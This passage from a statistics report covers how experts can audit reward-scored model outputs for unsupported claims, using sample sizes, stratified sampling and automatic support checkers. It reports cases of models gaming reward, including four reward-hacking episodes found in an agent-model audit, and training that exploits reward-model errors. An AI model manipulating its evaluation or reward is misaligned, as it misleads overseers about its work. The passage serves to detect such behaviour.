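The calculations so far treat each output as independent evidence, but claims within one answer are not independent. If a model misreads a page, every claim it draws from that page may lack support, and a rater who trusts the first claim may trust the rest. Several answers to the same prompt are also not independent.

Suppose experts check m claims from each answer. Let v be the variance of each claim's score and ρ the correlation between any two scores from the same answer. The variance of the sum of m scores consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv:

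mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the m claims in an answer were independent, each with variance v, their total would have variance mv. A correlation of ρ between the claims multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. The auditor multiplies the sample size needed for independent claims by the same factor. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 1,032 claims, from 207 answers, instead of 469 independent claims. An auditor who treated the claims as independent would report a standard error about a third too small.

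Miller gives a more general formula that works for groups of unequal size and reduces to the design effect when the groups are equal. When he applied it to results from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignored grouping. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the groups within each test were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. So 0.3 is a reasonable starting guess, but a pilot would give a better figure because none of these tests concerned citations.

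Extra claims from the same answer also have diminishing value. At a correlation of 0.3, five claims from one answer provide as much information as 2.3 independent claims. Twenty provide as much as 3, and no number can provide more than 3.3. If each claim took an expert the same time wherever it came from, the best plan would be to check one claim from each of many answers. In practice, experts also spend time opening an answer and reading its sources. If this costs C per answer and each claim then costs a further k, the cheapest number of claims per answer is

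m = √((C/k) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If reading the sources takes four times as long as checking one claim, this gives about three claims per answer. None of this applies if raters and experts both judge whole answers, because each answer then has only one score. The auditor would still have to account for several answers to the same prompt.

The analysis must account for the same groups. Kaplan's six wordings of each question were not independent, so he computed his intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times, keeping the six wordings together. An auditor can resample whole answers or prompts in the same way. Kaplan also cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

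A count of outputs can be misleading, as an audit of the model Occamy-1.0 shows. The Accio Team (2026) trained the model to carry out office tasks with software tools and checked whether it had earned reward by manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the work. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* describes the audit. Software first screened the complete records of the model's attempts for known tricks and for unusually high reward with little work. Reviewers then read each record in the context of its task, and suspicious records received a second, independent review. The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. In its latest audit, it confirmed four cases among 4,352 attempts, all from repeated attempts at the same task.

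Four cases in 4,352 is a rate of 0.09%. If the cases were independent, the standard error would be about half the rate. Because all four were in one task, Miller's formula gives a standard error about as large as the rate itself, a design effect of 4. Even this probably understates the uncertainty, because the formula works poorly when a single group contains every case. If the sample had missed that task, the audit would have found no cases. The Accio Team took the concentration as a sign that the cheating resulted from defects in tasks and evaluation software, not strategic deception by the model. That is plausible, but one faulty task is weak evidence about how many others have similar faults. To learn that, the team would need to sample more tasks, since further attempts at the same ones would add little.

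### When experts find no failures

Some failures are serious enough to matter even when they are too rare to move the gap, such as a fabricated quotation in an answer about drug doses. Suppose experts check n independent outputs and find no failure of this kind. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

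(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 155 checks without a failure, the true rate could still be 1.9%, or about 1 in 50. After 469, it could be 0.6%. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks, far more than a routine audit includes. If one failure does turn up, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

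The rule also shows how easily an audit can miss rare failures. If 1 output in 200 contains a fabricated quotation, a sample of 155 has only a 54% chance of including at least one. A developer who is concerned about such failures needs either a much larger sample or a way to direct experts to the outputs most likely to contain them.

In this calculation, n should count only independent outputs of the relevant kind. For the false approval share, n counts only approved outputs, so 155 checks with 80% approval give n = 124 and a bound of 2.4%. If experts find no failures in 300 claims from 60 answers, using n = 300 gives a bound of 1%, which is too low if failures tend to occur in the same answer. A cautious auditor would use n = 60 and report that up to 5% of answers may contain a failure.

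### Showing that a gap is small

Failing to detect a gap does not show that it is small. Suppose experts check 160 outputs, and raters approved 19 that the experts rejected and rejected 13 that the experts found supported (invented figures). The estimated gap is 3.75 points. McNemar's statistic is 6/√32 = 1.06, well below 1.96, so the auditor finds no significant gap. But the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the true gap could be zero or large enough to stop a release.

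To claim that a gap is small, the auditor should choose a limit before collecting the data and then run an equivalence test. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the limit. The auditor can reject this assumption if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the limit and plus the limit. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the auditor tests each end separately, with a 5% chance of error at each. In the invented example, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to 9.5 points, so the auditor can claim that the gap is below 10 points but not that it is below 5.

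An auditor concerned only about raters approving too much can test the upper limit alone. Let L be the limit and g the gap that the auditor expects. For an 80% chance of success,

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (q − g²) / (L − g)².

The constant 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided. The denominator is the distance between the expected gap and the limit, which largely determines how many outputs are needed. Assume again that raters reject 5% of outputs despite adequate support. If the true gap is zero, they also approve 5% without support, so disagreement is 10%, and showing that the gap is below 5 points takes about 248 outputs. It takes about 822 if the true gap is 2 points and about 8,600 if it is 4 points. A developer whose model has a true gap of 4 points would therefore struggle to prove that it is below 5. If the developer must also prove that the gap is above −L, the number of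 outputs needed when the true gap is zero rises from 248 to about 343.

Kaplan used the same kind of interval to report how large a change his tests could have missed when they found none. He fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it would accept resources it did not need. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of good answers differed by 1.2 points from that of the same model trained on correct advice (95% interval −3.2 to 1.4), which was good evidence that any decline was under 5 points. When he switched the reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. A statement that the gap is below 5 points likewise holds only for the prompts, search tools and generation settings used in the audit.

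### Labels for each gap size

The table gives the number of outputs that experts must check to detect a gap of each size, or growth in the gap of that size, with 80% power. Except in the 40% column, raters reject 5% of all outputs even though those outputs have adequate support, and the rest of the disagreement is false approvals. Growth starts from a gap of 5 points, and the figures for shared prompts assume a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below the stated size when the true gap is zero. Five claims per answer with a correlation of 0.3 would multiply these numbers by 2.2. Sampling some groups of outputs more heavily than others would change them, and testing many checkpoints would raise them.

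| Size (points) | Gap at one checkpoint | Same, with 40% disagreement | Growth, separate prompts (per checkpoint) | Growth, shared prompts (per checkpoint) | Showing that the gap is below this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1,568 | 5,021 | 3,980 | 1,995 | 990 |
| 5 | 469 | 1,254 | 1,060 | 534 | 248 |
| 7.5 | 242 | 556 | 498 | 253 | 110 |
| 10 | 155 | 312 | 295 | 151 | 62 |

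## What does sampling more high-approval outputs gain and cost?

An auditor can pick outputs at random or check a larger share of those with the highest reward scores. By checking more high-scoring outputs, the auditor learns more about the outputs that training is about to make more common, but usually gets less precise estimates for the model's outputs as a whole. These estimates will also be wrong unless the auditor corrects for the uneven sampling.

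### Why errors at the top matter more

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not they deserve their scores. A common version maximises the average reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training solves this problem exactly, the new probability of an answer to a given prompt is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward score and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β means that training pushes hard. Because the score is in the exponent, a small lead at the top can turn a rare answer into a common one.

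*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Answer C is the least acceptable, but the reward model scores it highest because of a surface feature. The last two columns apply the formula above to this example.

| | True acceptability | Reward score | Before training | Light training (β = 0.05) | Heavy training (β = 0.005) |
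|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 89% | 31% |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 5% | 69% |
| **Average acceptability** | | | **0.74** | **0.86** | **0.55** |

Light training helps because it mostly moves the model from B to A. Heavy training then moves it from A to C. A random audit of 100 answers before training would contain about two copies of C, which would hardly affect the overall figures, but an auditor who looked at the highest-scoring answers would see C immediately.

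In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to calculate which scoring errors most harm the trained model. If the reward model ranked the best responses in reverse order, the trained model did acceptably at first, then got much worse as training moved it further from the original. The trained model soon came close to the best possible result when the reward model ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly and misjudged the rest. These calculations assume an idealised reward model, but they suggest that a developer can tolerate many errors among low-scoring outputs and few among high-scoring ones.

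Errors among high-approval outputs do not always spread. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training with an automatic verifier that accepts or rejects each response. It tracks the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which corresponds to the false approval share. In an invented example, acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while this share rises from 10% to 35%. The average reward goes up by a third, but responses that are both accepted and correct fall from 54% of the total to 52%.

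In their analysis, two forces determine whether the wrong share grows. First, training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are, so an increase can lead to further increases. Second, learning to give correct responses also changes how often the model makes accepted errors. The habits that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones may make these errors more likely, in which case they spread faster, or less likely, in which case the wrong share can shrink. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise classifies some reward errors as harmless to training and some as helpful. Unsupported answers with high scores are therefore a warning, and the auditor needs a later checkpoint to find out whether they have spread.

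Moya and colleagues also proved that the training logs cannot show which accepted responses are wrong, because the verifier gives the same reward to a correct response and an accepted error. Their proof assumes that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. In practice, someone has to check the accepted outputs against something other than the reward to find the errors.

### Selecting on a noisy score

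High scores also deserve suspicion for a purely statistical reason. Suppose an output's reward score is its true quality X plus an error Z. Assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. The expected error at score s is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of Z with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance of Z with X + Z is just Var(Z), so

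expected error at score s = s × Var(Z) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, half of any lead in score is error. With both standard deviations at 1, the top fifth of outputs has an average score of 2.0, of which 1.0 is error, and the top 1% has an average score of 3.8, of which 1.9 is error. Errors average zero across all outputs, so a random sample could suggest that the reward model is fair even though it greatly overrates the outputs it scores highest. This overrating is known as the optimizer's curse, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it.

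By the same arithmetic, true quality at the top is 1.0 above average, so high-scoring outputs are still better than the rest, though by less than their scores imply. An auditor should expect the top fifth to have more support than the bottom fifth.

Real training can turn out worse than the formula predicts. In the formula, true quality always rises with the score, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that it eventually declined. They attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from. The reward model's errors on such outputs are consistent rather than random, so training can exploit them.

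### Strata and weights

An auditor can check more high-scoring outputs without distorting the overall result by dividing all outputs into groups, called strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. Reward scores are convenient for forming strata because every output already has one. Strata can also be based on raters' approval or an automatic checker's support scores. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) similarly combines strata with automatic ratings.

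Let W be a stratum's share of all outputs, n the number that experts check in it, and p the share with expert-verified support. The estimate of overall support is a weighted average, and its variance adds up the contributions from the strata:

overall support = sum of W × p

variance = sum of W² × p(1 − p) / n.

The variance formula assumes that experts check only a small fraction of each stratum.

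Suppose a checkpoint's outputs fall into three strata, and experts have time for 400 labels (all figures invented).

| | Share of outputs | Support | Labels, proportional | Labels, extra at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20% | 80% | 80 | 200 |
| Middle | 60% | 70% | 240 | 120 |
| Lowest scores | 20% | 40% | 80 | 80 |

True support is 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 66%. Increasing the top stratum's labels from its proportional share to 200 lowers the standard error there from 4.5 points to 2.8. But the middle stratum holds most of the outputs and loses half its labels, so the standard error of overall support rises from 2.3 points to 2.8. The 400 labels now estimate overall support only about as precisely as 263 proportionally allocated labels would.

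When auditors sample more high-approval outputs, they need to weight the results. Experts would find support in about 160 + 84 + 32 = 276 of the 400 outputs in this sample. An auditor who divided 276 by 400 without applying the weights would report 69% instead of 66%. If the previous audit had used proportional sampling, this mistake would look like a 3-point improvement in the model.

The easiest method is to give each audited output a sampling weight equal to the number of outputs it represents. If the checkpoint produced 10,000 outputs, each label in the top stratum represents 2,000/200 = 10 outputs, each middle label represents 50, and each bottom label represents 25. The same weights apply to every other estimate. For example, to estimate the false approval share, the auditor divides the total weight of approved, unsupported outputs by the total weight of all approved outputs.

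This works even if the scores are inaccurate, although the strata are then less useful. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) formed strata from language models' stated confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were overconfident, some of them badly. In 5,000 simulated audits of one model, the weighted estimates still centred on its true accuracy of 80.5%, because the sampling within each stratum was random.

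Labeling more high-approval outputs makes it easier to detect a fall in support among them. Suppose that by the next checkpoint, support in the top stratum has fallen from 80% to 65% and nothing else has changed, so overall support has dropped by only 3 points. Comparing the overall figures from two proportional audits of 400 labels each would detect this drop about 15% of the time. Comparing only the top strata, with 80 labels each, would detect it 58% of the time, and with 200 labels each, 93% of the time. Training reinforces outputs in the top stratum most strongly, so a problem may well appear there before the overall figures move. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the frequency of a known shortcut among high-scoring outputs as one of two signs that a model had begun to exploit its judge.

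### The best allocation for overall figures

An auditor who cares only about overall support should use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician who published it in 1934. Adding one label to a stratum reduces the overall variance by about W²S²/n², where S is the standard deviation within the stratum, √(p(1 − p)) for yes-or-no verdicts. If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there improves the estimate. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, which happens when

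n is proportional to W × S.

In the example, W × S is 0.080 for the top stratum, 0.275 for the middle and 0.098 for the bottom. Out of 400 labels, the strata get about 71, 243 and 86. The top stratum gets fewer labels than under proportional allocation because the verdicts within it vary less. Because 80% of its outputs are supported, its S is 0.40, compared with 0.46 in the middle stratum and 0.49 in the bottom one.

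| Allocation (top / middle / bottom) | Standard error, top stratum | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman: 71 / 243 / 86 | 4.7 | 2.26 |
| Proportional: 80 / 240 / 80 | 4.5 | 2.27 |
| Some extra at the top: 120 / 200 / 80 | 3.7 | 2.35 |
| Many extra at the top: 200 / 120 / 80 | 2.8 | 2.80 |

Oversampling the top stratum does not improve overall precision here, so it makes sense only if the auditor wants to know about that stratum for its own sake. The table also suggests a compromise, since raising the top stratum from 80 labels to 120 barely reduces overall precision, while raising it to 200 reduces it substantially.

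For the approval-support gap, the standard deviation of one score is √(q − g²), where q and g are now the disagreement rate and the gap within a stratum. If raters mistakenly approve unsupported answers mainly in the top stratum, scores there vary more and Neyman allocation gives that stratum more labels, though the increase is modest. For example, if raters and experts disagree on 20% of outputs in the top stratum and 10% in the others, with gaps of 16, 4 and 0 points from top to bottom, the strata get about 100, 225 and 75 labels. The top stratum's share of the labels rises from 20% to 25%, although its disagreement rate is twice that of the others.

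Proportional allocation is usually accurate enough. In the simulated audits by Choi and colleagues, 200 labels gave a typical error of 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. Giving every stratum the same number of labels increased the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in one or two strata. The increase in error from equal allocation depends on how unevenly the answers are spread across strata. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports another test of language models, in which equal and proportional allocation each reduced the squared error by about 9% compared with simple random sampling. An approximate version of Neyman allocation reduced it by 16%.

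Real auditors don't know the standard deviations before they collect labels, and guessing them from the scores is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried this on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked for support. Compared with proportional allocation, the score-based quotas lowered the squared error for 13 systems, by up to half, but raised it by 72% for one. That system's top stratum had scores close to 1, which implied that nearly every answer had support and the labels would vary little. The stratum's quota therefore fell from 25 labels to 5, but only 77% of its answers had support. An expert support audit is meant to find unsupported answers with confident scores, so cutting a stratum's quota because its scores are high is especially risky.

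Using a pilot sample, the obvious alternative, can bias the result. If the first ten outputs that experts check in a stratum all happen to have support, the stratum appears to have no variation, so it gets few further labels to correct a lucky result. If the ten had been mixed, the stratum would have received more labels, which would have diluted the first ten. Liu, Zou and colleagues found biases of up to 1.8 points when they set quotas from a pilot and then averaged all the labels together. Their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

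Choi and colleagues avoid the bias by counting each pilot output only for itself and using the later sample to represent the rest of the stratum. This wastes information, since ten pilot labels out of 2,000 outputs then have almost no influence. An audit that runs at several checkpoints can more simply set the quotas from the previous checkpoint's labels before anyone checks the current outputs. If the model has since changed, the quotas will be slightly inefficient, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

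### What happens if experts check only approved outputs

If experts audit only approved outputs, which are the ones that users see and training rewards, they fill in only the top row of the two-by-two table. That row is enough to estimate the false approval share. But rejected outputs are in cells c and d, and the approval-support gap also depends on cell c, while the rater's false positive rate also depends on cell d.

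If raters approve 80% of outputs and experts find that 10% of those lack support, unsupported approvals make up 8% of all outputs. Without expert labels on rejected outputs, the approval rate minus the support rate could be anywhere from 8 points, if none of the rejected outputs has support, to minus 12 points, if all of them do. More labels on approved outputs would not narrow this range much.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose screening test was positive, because the confirming test is unpleasant, such as a biopsy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.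 Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans but only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers and correctly rule out cancer in 58% of healthy patients. After correction for verification bias, these estimates become 57% and 91%.

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble biopsied patients with the same scan result. In an audit, the rater's judgment replaces the scan and the expert's replaces the biopsy. As an invented example, suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs, and experts check 200 of the approved ones and 20 of the rejected ones.

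| | Outputs | Checked | Supported | Unsupported | Supported, scaled up | Unsupported, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 720 | 80 |
| Rejected | 200 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 80 | 120 |

The checked outputs alone give a false positive rate of 20/32 = 63% and a gap of 5.5 points. Scaling each row up to its full size gives a false positive rate of 80/200 = 40% and a gap of zero. The false approval share is 10% either way because it uses only the approved row. Scaling up is the same calculation as the weighted estimator, with approval and rejection as the strata and weights of 4 and 10 respectively.

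The correction works because the auditor samples randomly within each row. If the auditor had picked the 20 rejected outputs because they looked interesting, scaling them up would give meaningless totals.

The correction is also fragile when the sample of rejected outputs is small. In Cronin and Vickers's example, changing the biopsy result of a single patient with a normal scan could raise the corrected share of cancers caught from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published cervical cancer study that reported a corrected figure of 100%, which one missed case among the women with negative tests would have reduced to 70%. In the audit above, if experts had found support in 5 of the 20 rejected outputs rather than 8, the estimated gap would have been 3 points instead of zero.

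To estimate the gap, experts should therefore check rejected outputs at a higher rate than approved ones. The standard deviation of the gap score is 0.30 among approved outputs, where 10% lack support, and 0.49 among rejected outputs, where 40% have support. Neyman allocation would divide the 220 labels into 156 approved and 64 rejected outputs, reducing the standard error of the gap from 2.8 points to 2.3. Rejected outputs would then receive 29% of the labels, although they make up only 20% of the total.

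Stratifying by approval requires raters to judge every output in the pool before experts can sample from it, whereas stratifying by reward uses scores that are already available. If the pool is only a sample of what the model produces, the approval rate also has sampling error, but with 1,000 rated outputs this adds less than 0.1 points to the standard error of the gap.

### Minimum quotas

Every stratum needs some labels, even one that looks uninteresting, because otherwise the auditor has to assume its failure rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues required at least two labels per stratum, the fewest that allow an estimate of variation. An audit should set a higher minimum, because two labels could easily miss even a common failure. Thirty seems a sensible minimum for a routine audit. If none of the 30 labels shows a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the stratum's failure rate at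 about 10%.

A minimum of this size limits the number of strata. With 400 labels, three to five strata are plenty. In one case reported by Liu, Zou and colleagues, 100 labels had to cover 40 strata, and 30 of those strata received only two labels each. Halving the number of score bands made the estimates more accurate. Choi and colleagues merged neighbouring strata until each contained at least 25 outputs.

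### Cut-offs when scores drift upward

The auditor can define the top stratum as the highest-scoring 20% of outputs at each checkpoint, or as all outputs above a fixed score, such as 3.0. Reward scores rise during training, so this choice affects what the audit measures across checkpoints. The cutoff for the top 20% rises with the scores, while a fixed cutoff includes a growing share of outputs.

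Rank-based cut-offs keep the strata the same size, so the auditor can reuse the quotas and weights. They also follow the outputs that training is reinforcing at the time. But the top 20% at a late checkpoint may have much higher scores than the top 20% at an early one, so comparing the two doesn't show whether a given score still means what it used to.

Fixed cut-offs do show this. Suppose the three strata in the example had fixed boundaries, and that by a late checkpoint they contain 60%, 35% and 5% of outputs, with support of 72%, 64% and 40%. Overall support has risen slightly, from 66% to 67.6%, but only because more outputs now have high scores. Support has fallen by 8 percentage points in the top stratum and by 6 in the middle one. A high score has become weaker evidence of support, as one would expect if the model were learning to exploit the reward model's errors.

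The disadvantage of fixed score bands is that the share of outputs in each band changes during training. If the auditor kept quotas of 200, 120 and 80 labels, a fifth of the experts' time would go to the 5% of outputs in the bottom band. Weights based on the old shares would also give the wrong overall figure. A good compromise is to sample by rank and record every score, then use the sampling weights to report support within fixed score bands as well.

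Fixed bands make sense only if the reward scale stays the same. Since only differences between reward scores matter, a score of 3.0 from a retrained reward model may not be comparable to a 3.0 from the old one. If the developer updates the reward model during training, the auditor should keep a copy of the original and use it to score outputs from every checkpoint.

Comparing scores across prompts causes a similar problem, because a "top stratum" of the highest scores overall could contain mostly answers to easy prompts rather than the answers that training favours. The formula for how training changes probabilities compares answers to the same prompt, so if every answer to a prompt scores high, those scores give none of them an advantage.

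To avoid this, the auditor can generate five answers to each prompt and rank them by score. The best answer goes into the top stratum, the worst into the bottom one and the other three into the middle, which gives strata of exactly 20%, 60% and 20%. The auditor then randomly assigns 200 prompts to the top stratum, 120 to the middle and 80 to the bottom. Experts check one answer per prompt, taken from its assigned stratum, so the verdicts are not clustered by prompt. Generating the additional answers takes some extra computing but no expert time.

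### Very unequal weights

Large differences between weights make overall estimates less precise. A standard approximation for the effective number of labels is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With weights of 10, 50 and 25, it gives 270 for the 400 labels, close to the 263 calculated above from the actual variances. The largest weight here is only five times the smallest, but the effective number of labels for overall estimates is already about a third lower.

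Large weights also magnify experts' mistakes. In the example, each label in the middle stratum stands for 50 of the 10,000 outputs, so one wrong verdict changes the estimate of overall support by half a percentage point. If the auditor had cut the middle stratum to 20 labels, each would stand for 300 outputs, and one wrong verdict would change the estimate by 3 points. An auditor can limit this effect by calculating, before sampling, how far a single label could move the overall estimate and adding labels to any stratum where the shift would be too large. A second expert should check the most heavily weighted outputs first.

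## Can an automatic support checker reduce the number of expert labels?

An automatic support checker is a model that reads a claim with its cited evidence and scores how likely the evidence is to support the claim. It takes little enough compute to run on every output. Its scores can make each expert label more informative, but they can't replace expert verdicts, because their errors can't be measured until experts have checked some of the same outputs. On one collection of question-answering systems, using a checker's scores to organise the sample was as useful as having about 1.5 to 3 times as many labels. The saving will probably shrink during training, especially if the checker or a similar model supplies the reward.

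### Correcting the checker's average

Suppose a checkpoint has produced 10,000 outputs and the checker passes 78% of them. Experts check a random 200, and the checker passes 11 points more of those 200 than the experts do. The natural estimate of support is 78 − 11 = 67%. In general,

support = average score over all outputs − average of (score − verdict) over audited outputs.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to medians and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians had long used the version for averages, which they call the difference estimator. The second term removes the checker's bias, whatever form it takes. But the audited outputs must be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and the checker must not have been trained on their labels. A checker trained on those labels would agree with them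 unusually well, which would make the correction too small.

Write n for the number of audited outputs and N for the number with scores. Then

variance = Var(score − verdict)/n + Var(score)/N.

The formula assumes the two sets are separate, which makes little difference when experts check 2% of the outputs. Since N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. Without a checker the variance would be Var(verdict)/n, so the checker helps only if its errors have a lower variance than the verdicts. If the checker in the example wrongly passes 14% of all outputs and wrongly fails 3%, the variance of its errors is 0.17 − 0.11² = 0.158, compared with 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221 for the verdicts. The standard error falls from 3.3 points to 2.8, the same reduction as having experts check about 274 outputs instead of 200 without the checker.

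A poor checker can make the estimate worse than having none. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the score a weight, λ. For an average, their estimator is

support = average verdict + λ × (average score over all outputs − average score over audited outputs).

If the audited outputs happen to have higher scores than the rest, they probably also have more support, so the formula adjusts their average verdict downward. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because the two average scores have the same expected value. When N is large, the best λ is Cov(verdict, score)/Var(score), the slope of a regression of verdicts on scores. In the example, this is about 0.68, and the 200 labels then give about the same precision as 311 labels without the checker. An auditor has to estimate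 λ from the labels, which adds a little noise with 200 labels but a lot with five.

Some developers will also want to use expert labels to improve the checker. They can train it on some of the labels and correct it with the rest. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use the same labels for both purposes, and found it consistently more precise than splitting them.

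### Approval as the predictor

An audit that averages approval minus support over random outputs is already a form of prediction-powered inference, with the rater's approval as the predictor and λ = 1. If raters judge all 10,000 outputs and experts judge 200 of them, the prediction-powered estimate of support is the overall approval rate minus the average of (approval − support) over the 200. Subtracting this estimate from the overall approval rate cancels the approval rate and leaves the average of (approval − support) over the 200, which is the usual estimate of the approval-support gap.

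Tuning λ can improve an ordinary gap audit even without a checker, provided that raters judge many more outputs than experts do. For example, if raters approve 80% of outputs, experts find support in 70%, and the two groups disagree on 20%, the best λ is 0.56. The variance per label falls from 0.19 to 0.16, so the audit needs about 16% fewer expert labels.

A support checker may help less in estimating the gap between approval and support than in estimating the support rate. Supported answers tend to get higher scores from the checker and more approval from raters, so subtracting support from approval removes much of what the checker could predict. Suppose, using invented figures, that the checker's score has a variance of 0.20, a covariance of 0.12 with expert verdicts and a covariance of 0.06 with approval. If raters judge only the audited outputs, the checker can predict the gap only through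 the difference between the two covariances, and it saves about 9% of the labels. If raters judge the whole pool, the auditor knows the approval rate almost exactly and can use the checker to estimate support alone, which saves about 27%.

### Budgeting expert reviews

Teams often justify an automatic judge by showing that it agrees with people on a small sample. They then discard the human ratings and rely on the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues for keeping the human ratings in the estimate and asks how many it needs. Let n* be the number of expert labels that would be enough without a checker, and R² the squared correlation between the checker's predictions and the experts' verdicts. Solving Kim's variance equation for n gives

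n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

For n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.70, Kim's formula gives 65 labels instead of 200. Scoring more outputs cannot reduce the number of labels below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. The formula can therefore be used to check whether more automatic scoring is worthwhile. With n* = 100 and R² = 0.1, doubling the scored outputs from 200 to 400 saves only three expert labels.

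The table applies the formula to an audit that would otherwise need 400 labels and has 10,000 scored outputs.

| R² between checker and experts | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 362 |
| 0.3 | 284 |
| 0.5 | 205 |
| 0.7 | 124 |

Even a mediocre checker saves some expert labels, so a checker doesn't need to agree closely with experts to be worth using. But R² is hard to know in advance, and Kim warns that an audit will have too few labels if its pilot overestimates R². If a pilot of 100 outputs gives an R² of 0.5, the true value could easily be between about 0.35, which would require 265 labels, and 0.63, which would require 150. A cautious auditor would plan for 265.

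A checker may also be reliable on some kinds of output and not on others. Kim considers two equal groups of 500 outputs, with R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 ordinary labels, experts need to label at least 33 outputs in the first group and 61 in the second, a total of 94. Using one sampling rate for both groups would take about 101 labels. In Kim's comparisons, the saving from unequal rates reached 12.9% when the groups had R² of 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% at 0.6 and 0.3. For most audits, that is too little to justify the risk of misjudging which group the checker is more reliable on.

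### Stratifying or correcting

An auditor can also use the checker's scores to form strata. StratPPI, which Fisch and colleagues introduced in 2024, forms strata this way and applies the weighted correction separately in each, with its own λ. It then combines the results, weighting each stratum by its size. This helps when the checker's errors differ between strata. In a simulation with two groups in which the predictions had different biases, the ordinary correction was barely better than using no predictions, while StratPPI was much better. When the groups were alike, StratPPI and the ordinary correction performed the same.

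When estimating how often source documents fully supported machine-written summaries, StratPPI with 300 human ratings was about as precise as a simple average of 600. On answers with cited evidence, it narrowed the confidence interval by up to about 30%, compared with 20% for the unstratified correction. But Fisch and colleagues didn't compare it with an average of human ratings alone over the same strata, so it's unclear from their results how much of the gain came from the correction.

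Liu, Zou and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. They took four collections of outputs that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each procedure selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true figure. Three of the collections recorded which of two answers people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, is closer to an expert support audit. In it, 19 systems each answered the same 1,000 questions and cited evidence, and the majority verdict of five raters determined whether the evidence supported each answer. A checker called AutoAIS had scored every answer. Each procedure could use 250 labels per system.

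The simplest procedure, the original mean, averages the labels of 250 answers picked at random. The ten-bin stratified mean sorts the answers by score into ten bins of 100 and averages the labels of 25 answers picked at random from each bin. The scores therefore influence which answers people check but do not enter the average. The oracle correction adds the weighted correction within each bin, using the best possible λ, which the experimenters calculated from all 1,000 human labels. No real auditor would have all those labels, but the oracle correction shows the most that a fixed linear correction could achieve.

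| Procedure on AttributedQA | Squared error (ten-bin mean = 1) |
|---|---|
| Original mean | about 1.5 to 3.0 |
| Ten-bin stratified mean | 1 |
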